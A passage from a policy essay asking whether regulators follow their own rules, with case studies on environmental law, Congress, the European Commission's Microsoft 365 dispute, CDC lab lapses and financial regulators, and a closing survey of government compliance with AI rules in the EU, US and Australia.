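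The demand for strong evidence fails its own standard if it covers every policy, including waiting. Strong evidence for waiting would be a record of cases in which it turned out better than acting early, but the histories cited by the demand's critics suggest the opposite. Casper and colleagues list tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as cases where industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. Steel likewise finds many cases of severe damage from too little precaution and relatively few in which too much precaution held up a useful technology. These are not random samples, because historians are more likely to study disasters than drugs that never reached the patients they could have helped. Still, the weakness of this evidence against waiting doesn't amount to strong evidence for it.

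The best answer from the principle's defenders is that it applies only to the "highly committal" policies Bommasani and his co-authors wrote about. A legislature that waits can still act next year, when it knows more, whereas a law creates agencies and compliance departments that are hard to get rid of. On this reading, waiting is exempt because it is easy to reverse. That exemption is not special pleading as long as the defenders treat easily reversed regulation the same way.

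That is a good answer, and it concedes most of what the critics want. A reporting duty that expires after two years commits a government to very little. The seventeen researchers themselves called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the researchers gave regulators no particular role in either. Sunstein, a critic of strong precaution, similarly suggested that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and even stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls.

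The answer also has a gap, since waiting is sometimes irreversible. If a developer kept no record of an incident this year, nobody can recover the missing information later, or recall a model once its weights are public. In those cases waiting is the committal policy and ought to meet the high standard.

The critics may also fall partly short of their opponents' standard. They call the risk of imposing some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" based on a comparison with a long list of possible harms from AI, but they don't measure the burden of the paperwork. They may well be right, and a trial run could check their claim.

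### "You do it too"

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* calls for better evidence but left out some evidence about its own authors. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded technology firms. The article later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not identify them.

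As an objection to the appeal itself, this is the tu quoque fallacy, because the article's arguments would be exactly as strong if academics with no outside interests had written it. But an undisclosed stake in the outcome is a fair reason to doubt what readers would otherwise take on trust, such as whether the authors surveyed the research fairly or would back regulation once the evidence came in.

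Compliance with a rule can suggest that it is feasible, just as an honest failure to follow it can suggest that it is unworkable. Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that their measures would overburden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments and releasing models in stages. These commitments are decent evidence that large companies could bear the duty, though a record of carrying them out would be better evidence. They are little help in judging whether a firm with thirty employees could bear it.

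A related charge concerns standards rather than conduct. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West. Heraclitus argues that everything is always changing, so the cow he took is no longer the cow the rancher owned, but he still expects his bank to remember who he is when he withdraws his money. Alexander also imagines a "Science Czar" who rejects one study after another that supports a minimum wage, each time for a respectable reason, and then declares the question settled by a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants. Each of the czar's demands is reasonable, but he makes them of only one side, which is hard to see until someone looks at his objections together.

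In one example from AI policy, members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren wrote to Newsom in 2024 to oppose the bill he later vetoed. Casper and colleagues quote their letter. The members criticised the bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks", but in the same sentence they raised a hypothetical risk themselves, warning that it "could have unintended consequences" for American competitiveness.

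Unequal standards are not always unfair, however. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, as Steel argues about science that informs policy. It can be reasonable to require stronger evidence for banning a model than for requiring a report on it, because a mistaken ban does more damage than a needless report. Anyone who wants stronger evidence that AI is dangerous than that regulating it is dangerous needs to justify the difference in the same way.

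## What happened when regulators had to obey their own rules?

Governments own power stations, run laboratories and buy office software, so many of their rules apply to themselves as well as to companies. Their record lets us check some of the predictions that follow from Madison, from Brennan and Buchanan, and from Hurwicz. A single scandal is poor evidence, because nobody holds hearings about the agencies that complied. It is better to start with a comparison that includes those agencies.

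### Public and private polluters

In the United States, public bodies and private firms do the same jobs under the same environmental laws, so the two can be compared. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) studied two federal statutes. The Clean Air Act limits emissions from large facilities. The Safe Drinking Water Act limits contaminants in tap water and requires utilities to test the water, report the results and tell customers about violations.

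The air data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. Konisky and Teodoro chose these two industries to compare similar facilities, since a public hospital is far more like a private hospital than a city incinerator is like an aluminium smelter. The water data covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned nearly 90% of them.

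Public facilities might break more rules for reasons that have little to do with ownership, for instance because they serve poorer places. The study therefore used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In simplified form, the equation is:

violations this year = a + b × public + c × (facility and area) + d × (earlier enforcement) + e × (last year's violations) + state and year effects

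Here "public" is 1 for a government facility and 0 for a private one, so a positive b means that public facilities break the rules more often than otherwise similar private ones. The facility-and-area term includes size, water source and local unemployment. For the water utilities, the left side is a count of violations. For the plants and hospitals, it is based on the odds that the facility was in violation at all. A second set of equations, limited to facilities that had broken a rule, modeled whether the regulator punished them.

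| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation in a year | about 9% more likely | yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | about 20% more likely | yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | yes |
| Any punitive measure after a Clean Air Act violation | about 1% less likely | no |
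| Fine after a Clean Air Act violation | about 20% less likely | yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | about 3% less likely | no |

These gaps are modest. In a given year about 11% of the plants and hospitals violated the Clean Air Act, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. The largest gap is in monitoring violations, such as late samples and missing reports. Konisky and Teodoro consider these the better measure of management's behavior, because a well-run utility can exceed a contaminant limit if its river is dirty, but a missed sample is the utility's own fault.

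The evidence on punishment is weaker, since two of the three differences could easily be chance, though the finding on fines is much firmer. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data include practically every facility, so there is no sampling error. This is only half convincing, because even a complete record of what regulators did reflects a lot of luck. If ownership made no difference at all, a gap as large as the one for drinking water would turn up about 18% of the time.

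There are other reasons for caution. When the air comparison was widened to every large facility, the public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer significant. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec had concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro say its figures show several differences between public and private systems. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky called the evidence "pretty good" and warned against simplistic conclusions.

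Konisky and Teodoro argue that public bodies do worse for political reasons. A private utility can usually recover the price of a new filter from its customers, but the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade elected officials to raise rates. The city also has less to fear from breaking the rule. It has no competitor to lose customers to, and a fine takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect. Regulators also can't credibly threaten to shut down some public bodies, as with the Environmental Protection Agency and the US Navy.

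Public bodies also have allies in legislatures. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, fought environmental law over its Tellico Dam, lost in a series of court decisions, and then got an exemption from Congress. In 1977, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had already concluded from such episodes that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

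This explanation fits the results, but the study did not measure the political consequences for anyone. Public facilities may also do harder work, because governments often provide services that no private firm wants to provide.

Most of these public bodies did not write the rules, which complicates their use as examples of self-application. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, and a town council has no more say over the Clean Air Act than a power company does. Federal facilities are closer to self-application. There were few of them (15 power plants, 49 hospitals and 73 water utilities), but they too tended to have more violations than private facilities under both acts.

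These findings are weak evidence against the two acts. Similar private facilities complied more often, which suggests that the requirements were workable and the problem was with the public owners or the regulators who policed them. The findings do weaken Madison's argument that lawmakers would be restrained if their laws applied fully to themselves and their friends, because a law can formally apply to everyone while a public hospital is less likely to be fined than a private one nearby.

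### Congress as an employer

For decades, Congress passed laws on overtime, discrimination and workplace safety from which it largely exempted itself. The Congressional Accountability Act of 1995 ended much of this exemption by applying eleven such laws to the legislative branch. The new Republican majority had campaigned on the idea and made it the first law of the session.

The act also created the Office of Compliance, an independent agency that handles disputes with staff and inspects the buildings. It is now called the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights.

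According to Safety+Health's *Workplace hazards in Congress have declined*, inspectors found 13,141 hazards in congressional workplaces during the 109th Congress (2005–2006), 9,250 during the 110th and 5,400 during the 111th, a 59% fall in four years. This happened without fines, so inspection and publicity seem to have helped.

A raw count, however, gives a frayed cable the same weight as a blocked fire exit, and some of the worst problems persisted. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Occupational Safety and Health Inspections* (2022), which covers the 115th Congress (2017–2018), has sections on fire-safety citations for the Capitol, the Cannon House Office Building and the Russell Senate Office Building, and on three more at the Library of Congress. The *116th Congress Occupational Safety and Health Inspections Biennial Report* repeats the citations for the Capitol, Cannon and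 Russell buildings and two of the Library's three. Bringing an old staircase up to a modern fire code costs far more than replacing a cable.

The later totals cannot show whether Congress kept improving, because they are not comparable with the earlier ones. From 2011 the office concentrated its inspections on the areas with the highest risk of death or serious injury, which was a sensible use of a small staff.

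The 1995 act allows no civil penalties against Congress, whereas a private employer who ignored a citation for years would face mounting fines. According to the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Safety Inspections*, the inspectors report their results to congressional leaders and to the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after the buildings. The people who learn of the problems are therefore largely those responsible for them, and the congressional leaders also vote on the inspectors' budget. Roll Call's *Harassment Claims Up, Safety Hazards Down Among Capitol Workforce* (2011) reported that the same inspectors also checked whether buildings were accessible to disabled people, but gave that work lower priority. The head of a disability rights group said a lack of money for it would be "devastating".

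Some exemptions remained after the act passed. Safety+Health's *Congress houses more than 6,000 safety and health hazards* reported that the office wanted Congress to keep safety records and to protect employees from retaliation for reporting violations, both of which Congress had long required of private employers. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents from federal agencies, has never covered Congress either. These gaps make violations harder to discover. Such exemptions do more damage than their modest wording suggests, because they let a legislature accept every substantive duty with little risk of being caught violating one.

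The complaints procedure was also easier on Congress than on other employers. Staff who alleged harassment had to go through counselling and mediation before they could sue, and the Treasury paid the settlements. After a run of scandals in 2017, Congress amended the act in 2018. It dropped the counselling and mediation requirement and made members repay the Treasury for harassment settlements.

Madison's argument implies that lawmakers who become subject to a burdensome law will try to soften it for everybody. Congress repealed none of the eleven laws. But members faced no fines and the procedures favored them, so their burden was light and this is a weak test of his argument. The 2018 amendment is more interesting because lawmakers imposed a cost on themselves once voters were paying attention, as Madison said they would.

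### The Commission's office software

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law. EU institutions fall under a separate law, Regulation 2018/1725, which imposes very similar duties. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority, enforces that regulation.

In May 2021 the EDPS began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Outlook and Teams. The EU's highest court had recently struck down the main legal basis for sending personal data to the United States. Almost three years later, the EDPS concluded that the Commission was breaking the law. The Commission had failed to meet two basic duties. According to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), its contract with Microsoft did not specify clearly enough what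 personal data the company would collect or why, and it had not ensured that data leaving Europe kept an equivalent level of protection.

The EDPS gave the Commission nine months, until 9 December 2024, to stop the flow of data to Microsoft and its subcontractors in any country whose privacy protection the EU had not recognised as adequate, and to comply with the rules in all other respects.

The Commission responded much as a company would have. Its spokesman Johannes Bahrke said in Brussels Signal's *EC accused of breaking own data protection rules again* (2024) that it took its obligations seriously, but that complying seemed likely to "undermine the current high level of mobile and integrated IT services". heise's *Microsoft 365* reported that the Commission and Microsoft both sued the Commission's supervisor in May.

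Bahrke's complaint deserves to be taken seriously. He said the decision could also affect other commercial software. If the institution that drafted Europe's privacy rules couldn't use ordinary office software lawfully, even with its own legal service and a great deal of buying power, perhaps the rules were unworkable for everyone.

The Commission filed a compliance report three days before the deadline, and seven months of talks followed. In July 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) declared the violations remedied (Wiewiórowski, 2025, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*). The contract now specified the types of data, the purposes, and the countries to which data could go. Microsoft had also moved more of its processing into Europe. The Commission and Microsoft then dropped their lawsuits, according to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025*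 (2026).

Three details make this outcome less impressive. Wiewiórowski relied on measures that the Commission had "implemented or scheduled", so part of the remedy was not yet in place. He also accepted that a few transfers to countries without adequate protection could continue under an exception for important reasons of public interest, because they were rare and limited. A private company, such as a furniture maker, would find it much harder to argue that its email serves such an interest. Finally, the EDPS's announcement of the clearance, *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025), notes that the case covered only certain provisions and did not certify the Commission's compliance with the rest.

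The Commission could also renegotiate with Microsoft in a way that a small firm cannot, so its success shows that the rule was feasible for a very large customer. It did, however, offer the improved contract terms to the other EU institutions. One would hope for that result from a trial run, although the Commission did not volunteer for this one.

Fines played little part. Under Better Regulation's text of *Article 66 Administrative fines*, the EDPS can fine an institution only if it disobeys an order. The EDPS's *Administrative Fines and Sanctions under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2019) puts the maximum at €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year. For a company, the GDPR's ceiling is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities issued about €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. Raising the cap on institutions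 would not help much, because they pay fines with public money, which goes back into the EU's own budget. The main threat was the order to cut off the data, which could leave an institution without email.

The supervisor's limited capacity was the weak point. In February 2025 the EDPS closed its investigations into other cloud services that EU bodies bought from Microsoft and Amazon, citing a shortage of resources and a wish to avoid inconsistency while the Commission's lawsuit against it was pending. The lawsuit therefore gave other EU institutions some relief, regardless of its merits.

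Thomas Bindl, a private citizen living in Germany, had more success with a much smaller case against the European Commission. In March 2022 he registered for an event on the website of the Conference on the Future of Europe, a series of public debates that the Commission helped to run. He clicked "Sign in with Facebook", which sent his IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, to Facebook's American parent company. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025) reports that the EU had no decision in force at the time recognising American privacy protection as adequate, and that the Commission had put no contractual safeguard in place. The court held that this was a sufficiently serious breach and awarded Bindl the €400 he had asked for.

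He lost most of his other claims. One connection he complained about had gone to a server in Munich, and another had reached the United States only because his technical settings made him appear to be there. The court also dismissed his claim for a further €800 over the Commission's handling of his request for information. He appealed on several of these points, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl* (2025).

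€400 is a trivial sum to the Commission, but the ruling may matter more because thousands of websites have the same button. A court has now said that an institution is responsible for the transfer when it displays the link, even though the visitor clicks it. Bindl also didn't need permission to sue, so enforcing the rule depends less on an overstretched supervisor.

When an institution loses this kind of argument, the legislature may be able to change the law in its favor, as Congress did for the Tellico Dam. In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data about people with no established link to crime. Within months, the Parliament and the member states amended Europol's governing law to let it keep such data. The EDPS went to court, arguing that two of the new provisions interfered with its independence. According to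 the EDPS, an adviser to the Court of Justice concluded in May 2025 that the supervisor had the right to bring the case. The court had not ruled by the end of that year.

Privacy regulators, too, are sometimes reluctant to follow the rules they enforce. A Bavarian law denied people access to the state data protection authority's files on their complaints. According to PPC Land's *EU court's top adviser says data watchdogs must honor GDPR access requests*, another adviser to the court concluded in April 2026 that such authorities must obey the GDPR like anyone else who holds personal data, and that the Bavarian law was incompatible with it.

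### Anthrax at the regulator's own laboratory

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles anthrax and also helps regulate the other laboratories that do. Together with the Department of Agriculture, it runs the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees American laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins.

The CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax* describes how a scientist in the agency's bioterrorism laboratory prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, on 5 June 2014 for a machine that identifies species quickly. The scientist treated the samples to kill the bacteria, and colleagues then took them to laboratories with weaker protections. Eight days later someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate meant to show that the treatment had worked.

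The CDC later testified that the material on the plate had been treated for only ten minutes, while everything that left the secure laboratory had been treated for 24 hours. The transferred samples may therefore have been harmless. But CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs* reported that the laboratory had not used a validated procedure, so nobody could be sure. Dozens of workers had potentially been exposed, but none fell ill.

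The Department of Agriculture investigated the CDC separately and found problems beyond the serious lapses the CDC had admitted in its own report only days before. *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems* (Stobbe, 2014) lists some of the findings, including expired disinfectant, dangerous germs carried in Ziploc bags, and potentially exposed workers who were not examined for five days.

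A more embarrassing mistake then came to light. In March the CDC had sent poultry researchers at the Department of Agriculture a culture of a fairly mild bird flu that was contaminated with H5N1, a far deadlier strain. The researchers found the contamination and told the CDC's flu laboratory in May, but the CDC's administrators did not learn of it until July, according to the AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014).

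The CDC (2014) attributed the delay to its staff's lack of "awareness and understanding about reporting requirements" for such germs, although the CDC itself helped to run the programme that set those requirements. It also blamed a scientist who had not followed established practice and the lack of an approved protocol for the work. It judged that the contaminated shipment had probably endangered no one, since both laboratories had handled it under conditions suitable for H5N1.

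The CDC is a huge organisation, and the expertise of the staff who inspected other laboratories had not reached the staff handling the flu samples. This was not hypocrisy, which requires somebody to know the rule and ignore it. The same could happen at any proposer with thousands of employees, so the compliance test should look at the people doing the dangerous work rather than at what the head office knows.

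The accidents also count against the argument that regulators learn by doing. The CDC had handled dangerous germs for decades without learning to check its protocols. It learned from a public failure and the investigation that followed, by an agency that did not answer to the CDC's director. The CDC suspended all transfers out of its most secure laboratories until it had reviewed their procedures one by one. It also appointed a director of laboratory safety and brought in outside experts to advise. In the flu laboratories, it introduced tests for cross-contamination before shipping and trained staff on which incidents to report.

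The consequences also reached laboratories that had done nothing wrong. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for certain experiments that might make flu and some other viruses more dangerous, citing recent accidents at federal laboratories as part of the reason. A regulator's failure to follow its own rules can therefore lead to stricter rules for everyone else. This may be the right response if the regulator's laboratories were among the better ones.

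### Examiners of banks and companies

Financial regulators impose standards on other people's paperwork, so their own paperwork is fair game.

The Federal Reserve tests whether the largest American banks could survive a severe recession. It runs each bank's figures through the Fed's own models, and a bad result can limit what the bank pays its shareholders. In 2011 the Fed had issued guidance to banks on managing the risk that a model is wrong, which included keeping an inventory of their models and having someone other than the developers check them. In October 2015 the Fed's inspector general published an evaluation that used this guidance to assess how the Fed validated its own stress-test models. The Fed had identified several weaknesses itself, but the inspector general recommended further improvements, including to the Fed's model inventory and to staffing, because validation relied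 too heavily on a few key people.

These criticisms are mild, but Brennan and Buchanan's point about uneven harm applies fairly strongly here. A mistake in one bank's model misleads only that bank, while a mistake in the Fed's model could lead it to misjudge all the big banks in the same direction. An examiner can press a bank to fix such gaps and can restrict its business if it refuses, but the inspector general could only make recommendations.

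After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required listed companies to assess their internal controls, the routine checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, and to have an outside auditor examine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the detailed rules, but its own controls fell short. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the SEC's accounts for fiscal 2004 and found three material weaknesses, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error could slip through. One concerned the SEC's records of the penalties and repayments it had ordered from wrongdoers. Auditors found further material weaknesses for fiscal 2010.

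A listed company has to disclose such a weakness to investors, who may sell its shares. The SEC has no shareholders, so it suffered only some embarrassment. Still, the weaknesses are little evidence that the rule was bad, since thousands of companies passed the same examination during that time.

In 2010 the Dodd–Frank Act required the SEC to assess its own internal controls every year and the Government Accountability Office to report on them, a literal case of self-application. The same act permanently exempted smaller listed companies from an outside auditor's examination of their internal controls. Those companies had complained about the cost for years, so the SEC's own troubles probably had little to do with the exemption. A regulator's own experience may not reveal what is wrong with a rule. The SEC is a large organisation with a large budget, so its experience could not show it what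 an audit costs a firm with forty employees.

### The cases compared

Outsiders, including a rival agency, an auditor and a website visitor, detected most of these failures. The main exception is the anthrax accident, where a CDC scientist spotted the growth on the plate. This pattern is partly an artefact of selection, because a failure becomes a precedent only when somebody has both the right to look and a reason to publish. The table therefore omits agencies that nobody inspects, and their record may well be worse.

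The two columns on the rules are also easy to misread. Every rule survived, but this is weak evidence that the rules were good, because governments rarely repeal a law because an official broke it. "Improved" can mean either that the rule changed or that the offender learned to follow it, and the second was much more common.

| Case | Who detected the failure? | Could anyone penalise it? | Did the rule survive? | Was it improved? |
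|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public power plants, hospitals and water utilities | Environmental regulators, partly from the facilities' own reports | Yes, but public plants and hospitals were less likely to be fined | Yes | No change that can be traced to the public facilities' record |
| US Congress, workplace laws | Its independent inspectors, and staff who complained | Inspectors could issue citations but not fines; since 2018 members repay harassment settlements | Yes | Yes for harassment complaints; gaps in record-keeping and staff protection persisted |
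| European Commission, Microsoft 365 | The EDPS | Yes, by suspending data flows; small fines for disobeying an order | Yes | The rule stayed the same; the contract improved, and other institutions can use it |
| European Commission, Bindl | A website visitor | Yes, a court awarded €400 | Yes | The text stayed the same; the court clarified who is responsible for a sign-in link |
| CDC, anthrax | A CDC scientist; the Department of Agriculture found further lapses | The Department of Agriculture could require corrections | Yes | Mainly the CDC's own procedures |
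| CDC, bird flu | Department of Agriculture poultry researchers | The Department of Agriculture could require corrections | Yes | The CDC's testing and its training on what to report |
| Federal Reserve, stress-test models | Its inspector general, and the Fed's own reviewers | No, the inspector general could only recommend | Yes | The recommendations concerned the Fed's practice, not its guidance to banks |
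| SEC, internal controls | The Government Accountability Office | No fines; publicity and pressure from Congress | Yes, though Congress exempted smaller companies from the outside audit of controls | Congress added a yearly assessment of the SEC itself |

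## Do governments follow their own rules on AI?

During the dispute over its Microsoft contract, the European Commission faced a maximum fine of €50,000 per infringement from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the EDPS fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for misusing AI. The United States and Australia have also written rules for their own agencies' use of AI, but those rules carry no fines.

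### Smaller fines and a large exclusion

The AI Act covers public bodies as well as companies. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses. Many of the high-risk uses, such as assessing benefits claims and asylum applications, are mainly government work.

| Breach | Maximum fine for a company | Maximum fine for an EU institution |
|---|---|---|
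| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | €1.5 million |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | €750,000 |

For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a prohibited practice, over 460 times the Commission's maximum. When the EDPS sets a fine, it must also consider the institution's annual budget, its earlier breaches and whether the institution reported the problem, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

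DATUREX's *Administrative fines on Union institutions, bodies, offices and agencies* attributes the lower ceilings on fines to the institutions' tax funding. As the Microsoft case suggested, tax funding is a better reason to use another kind of penalty, such as an order to stop, than to keep fines small.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act, which covers fines for companies, also applies to national ministries, police forces and town councils, but it lets each member state decide how far its own public authorities can be fined. A government can therefore exempt its ministries from fines while fining a company for the same conduct. The member states' governments negotiated and approved the act, so they gave themselves this option.

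The act also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers a private firm that builds AI only for an army, but not ordinary police work. The legal reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The usual practical reason is secrecy. Secrecy would justify withholding test results from the public, but it is a poor reason for having no duty to test, and nobody would accept it from a company with valuable trade secrets.

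It is still hard to check whether anyone complies with most of the EU AI Act. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The delay helps companies as well as governments, so it is not special treatment for governments.

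### Waivers in Washington

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued M-24-10, a memorandum on how federal agencies must govern their own use of AI. A new administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two.

The current memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" systems, those whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Before using one, an agency must test it and assess in writing its expected benefits and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. People harmed by the system must be able to appeal.

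Langevin found that the older memorandum was stricter in several ways. It required a public notice in plain language and a way for people to opt out of some systems. It also required continuous monitoring, whereas agencies now decide for themselves how often and how thoroughly to reassess a system. The signature is an improvement, though, because it attaches a name to the decision.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices if following it would "create an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work. Small pilot projects are exempt if the same officer approves and tracks them. If a law for AI companies had a clause like this, a company's own head of AI could skip a safety test because it was holding up important work, as long as they told the government. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would be very unlikely to accept this, since they want auditors with no financial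 interest in the developer.

Agencies sometimes have a better excuse than companies for not complying. An agency that already relies on a system to pay pensions can't stop paying them while somebody finishes an assessment. But that would justify a short waiver with an end date, granted by someone outside the agency.

M-25-21 gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put the practices in place for high-impact systems or stop using those systems. A month before the deadline, Langevin reported that the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still working out how to grant and track waivers. The Department of Labor said it expected to need no waivers.

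Better figures exist on compliance with earlier duties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 current government-wide requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance. In December 2023, GAO had made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out the AI rules then in force. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out a total of four recommendations, and the other 16 had carried out none. Langevin also cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI rules of the time. Nearly half of agencies had failed to publish a required inventory of their AI uses.

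Some of this was the fault of the budget office, which writes the rules. GAO had found that agencies could not write plans consistent with the office's guidance because the office had not yet issued it. The office has since carried out at least one recommendation, but its officials declined to meet GAO for the 2025 report, so its account of the delays is missing.

Langevin's main explanation is a lack of capacity. Some chief AI officers have a dedicated staff and technical expertise, while others do the job on an acting basis or alongside unrelated work. This explanation fits the probation agency well but the Department of Homeland Security less well. The department has a well-developed system for reviewing AI, which includes tracking every waiver and reporting it to the budget office, yet Langevin lists its existing waivers as undisclosed. A shortage of staff can't explain why a department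 would keep a list of waivers and not publish the total.

### Counting Australia's transparency statements

Australia chose a lighter approach than the EU. In *Dozens of Australian government agencies miss AI transparency deadlines after soft regulation*, Wilson reported for the ABC, the national broadcaster, that the government decided existing laws would suffice and left each agency to police its own use of AI. It mainly required agencies to publish a statement by 28 February 2025 on how they use AI and with what safeguards. Defence and the intelligence agencies were exempt, and the policy only encouraged government corporations to take part.

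Almost 40% of the agencies required to publish missed the deadline, according to InnovationAus' *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline*. Information Age reported that 55 met it. That is a poor result for a document that only has to give a high-level overview.

Later counts differ widely. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, began looking for the statements in August 2025. There was no public list of the statements or of the agencies that had to publish them. They started with an automated Google search, as a technically skilled member of the public might, and then checked the agencies' websites one by one. In November the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy, gave them its own list.

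| Date | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Information Age | Agencies that met the deadline | 55 |
| From August 2025 | Weatherall and colleagues | Statements found by automated Google search | 29 at first, then 110 links with a refined search |
| From August 2025 | Weatherall and colleagues | Statements found through 198 agency websites | 101 |
| November 2025 | DTA | Agencies it considered bound that had published | 92 of 92 |
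| March 2026 | DTA | The same | 94 of 94, plus 20 volunteers |

In an early article on their results, the researchers divided 101 statements by 224 agencies to get a compliance rate of about 45%. That figure is too low, as they partly acknowledged, because many of the 224 agencies had no duty to publish a statement. The researchers also understandably missed at least one statement, from the Bureau of Meteorology, which was moving to a new website. They had probably searched the old one.

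The DTA's 100% figure has the opposite problem, because the DTA decides which agencies count. Its list of 92 included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014 and has no website. Weatherall and colleagues found no statement from 30 bodies that the policy might cover, including the Reserve Bank, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and the agency that runs disability insurance. The DTA considers some of those out of scope, according to Region (2026). Either side may be right about a given body, but their disagreement shows that the rule didn't make clear which bodies it covered, a serious defect in a rule with one main demand.

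The wording of the disclosure requirement also caused problems. Agencies had to disclose any use where the public might interact directly with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. Nineteen of the 110 statements denied any such use by repeating or paraphrasing this wording. Such a denial could mean that the public never deals with the agency's AI, or that it does so constantly but an official checks the output. Weatherall and colleagues call this "literal compliance" and blame the drafting, because the standard combines several different situations. The agencies were responsible for other failures. Fourteen statements didn't address human oversight at all, including seven from agencies that were using AI.

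Lucy Poole, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) official in charge of the policy, told Information Age that agencies only had to give "an overview of their intended AI use". This is accurate, so an agency could satisfy the rule without telling the public much. In March 2026 the DTA opened a central register of the statements, as Weatherall and colleagues had recommended, and said it was working with agencies on the statements' quality (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026).

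Agencies that published nothing faced no penalty, and Weatherall and colleagues doubt that a court would enforce the policy. But Australia's next AI deadline suggests that the lack of a penalty doesn't explain the missed deadline. Agencies had to appoint a chief AI officer by 1 July 2026, and on 22 May only 37 of 104 had told the Department of Finance (2026) that they had done so. By the deadline, 104 of 106 had, as Information Age (2026) reported, and one of the two exceptions was created that day.

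This duty was much easier than writing an honest transparency statement, which requires an agency to find out how its staff use AI. An agency can give an existing employee a new title in an afternoon, and the government had said the person need not be a technical expert. The Department of Finance was also publishing the number of appointments as the deadline approached, so a late agency could expect somebody to notice.

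Making the appointment compulsory seems to have mattered as well. Only 18 of the 74 government corporations, which the policy "strongly encouraged" to appoint an officer, had reported doing so. Some may have appointed one without reporting it, since neither was required. Still, 24% is far below the 98% for bodies that had to appoint an officer, even though the rule carries no fine.

Australian law requires agencies to inform the public about automated decisions, but this has not guaranteed disclosure. The country's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with authority to make such decisions, and only 17% disclosed that they used automation, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Some of the others may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency with authority to automate decisions may not use it, but the public cannot tell which.

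Unwillingness looks like a weak explanation for most Australian agencies, because nearly all of them eventually did what the DTA asked. Low priority and an unclear rule are better explanations. The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, came close to admitting the low priority when she told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that leadership on AI had been "patchy" across agencies.

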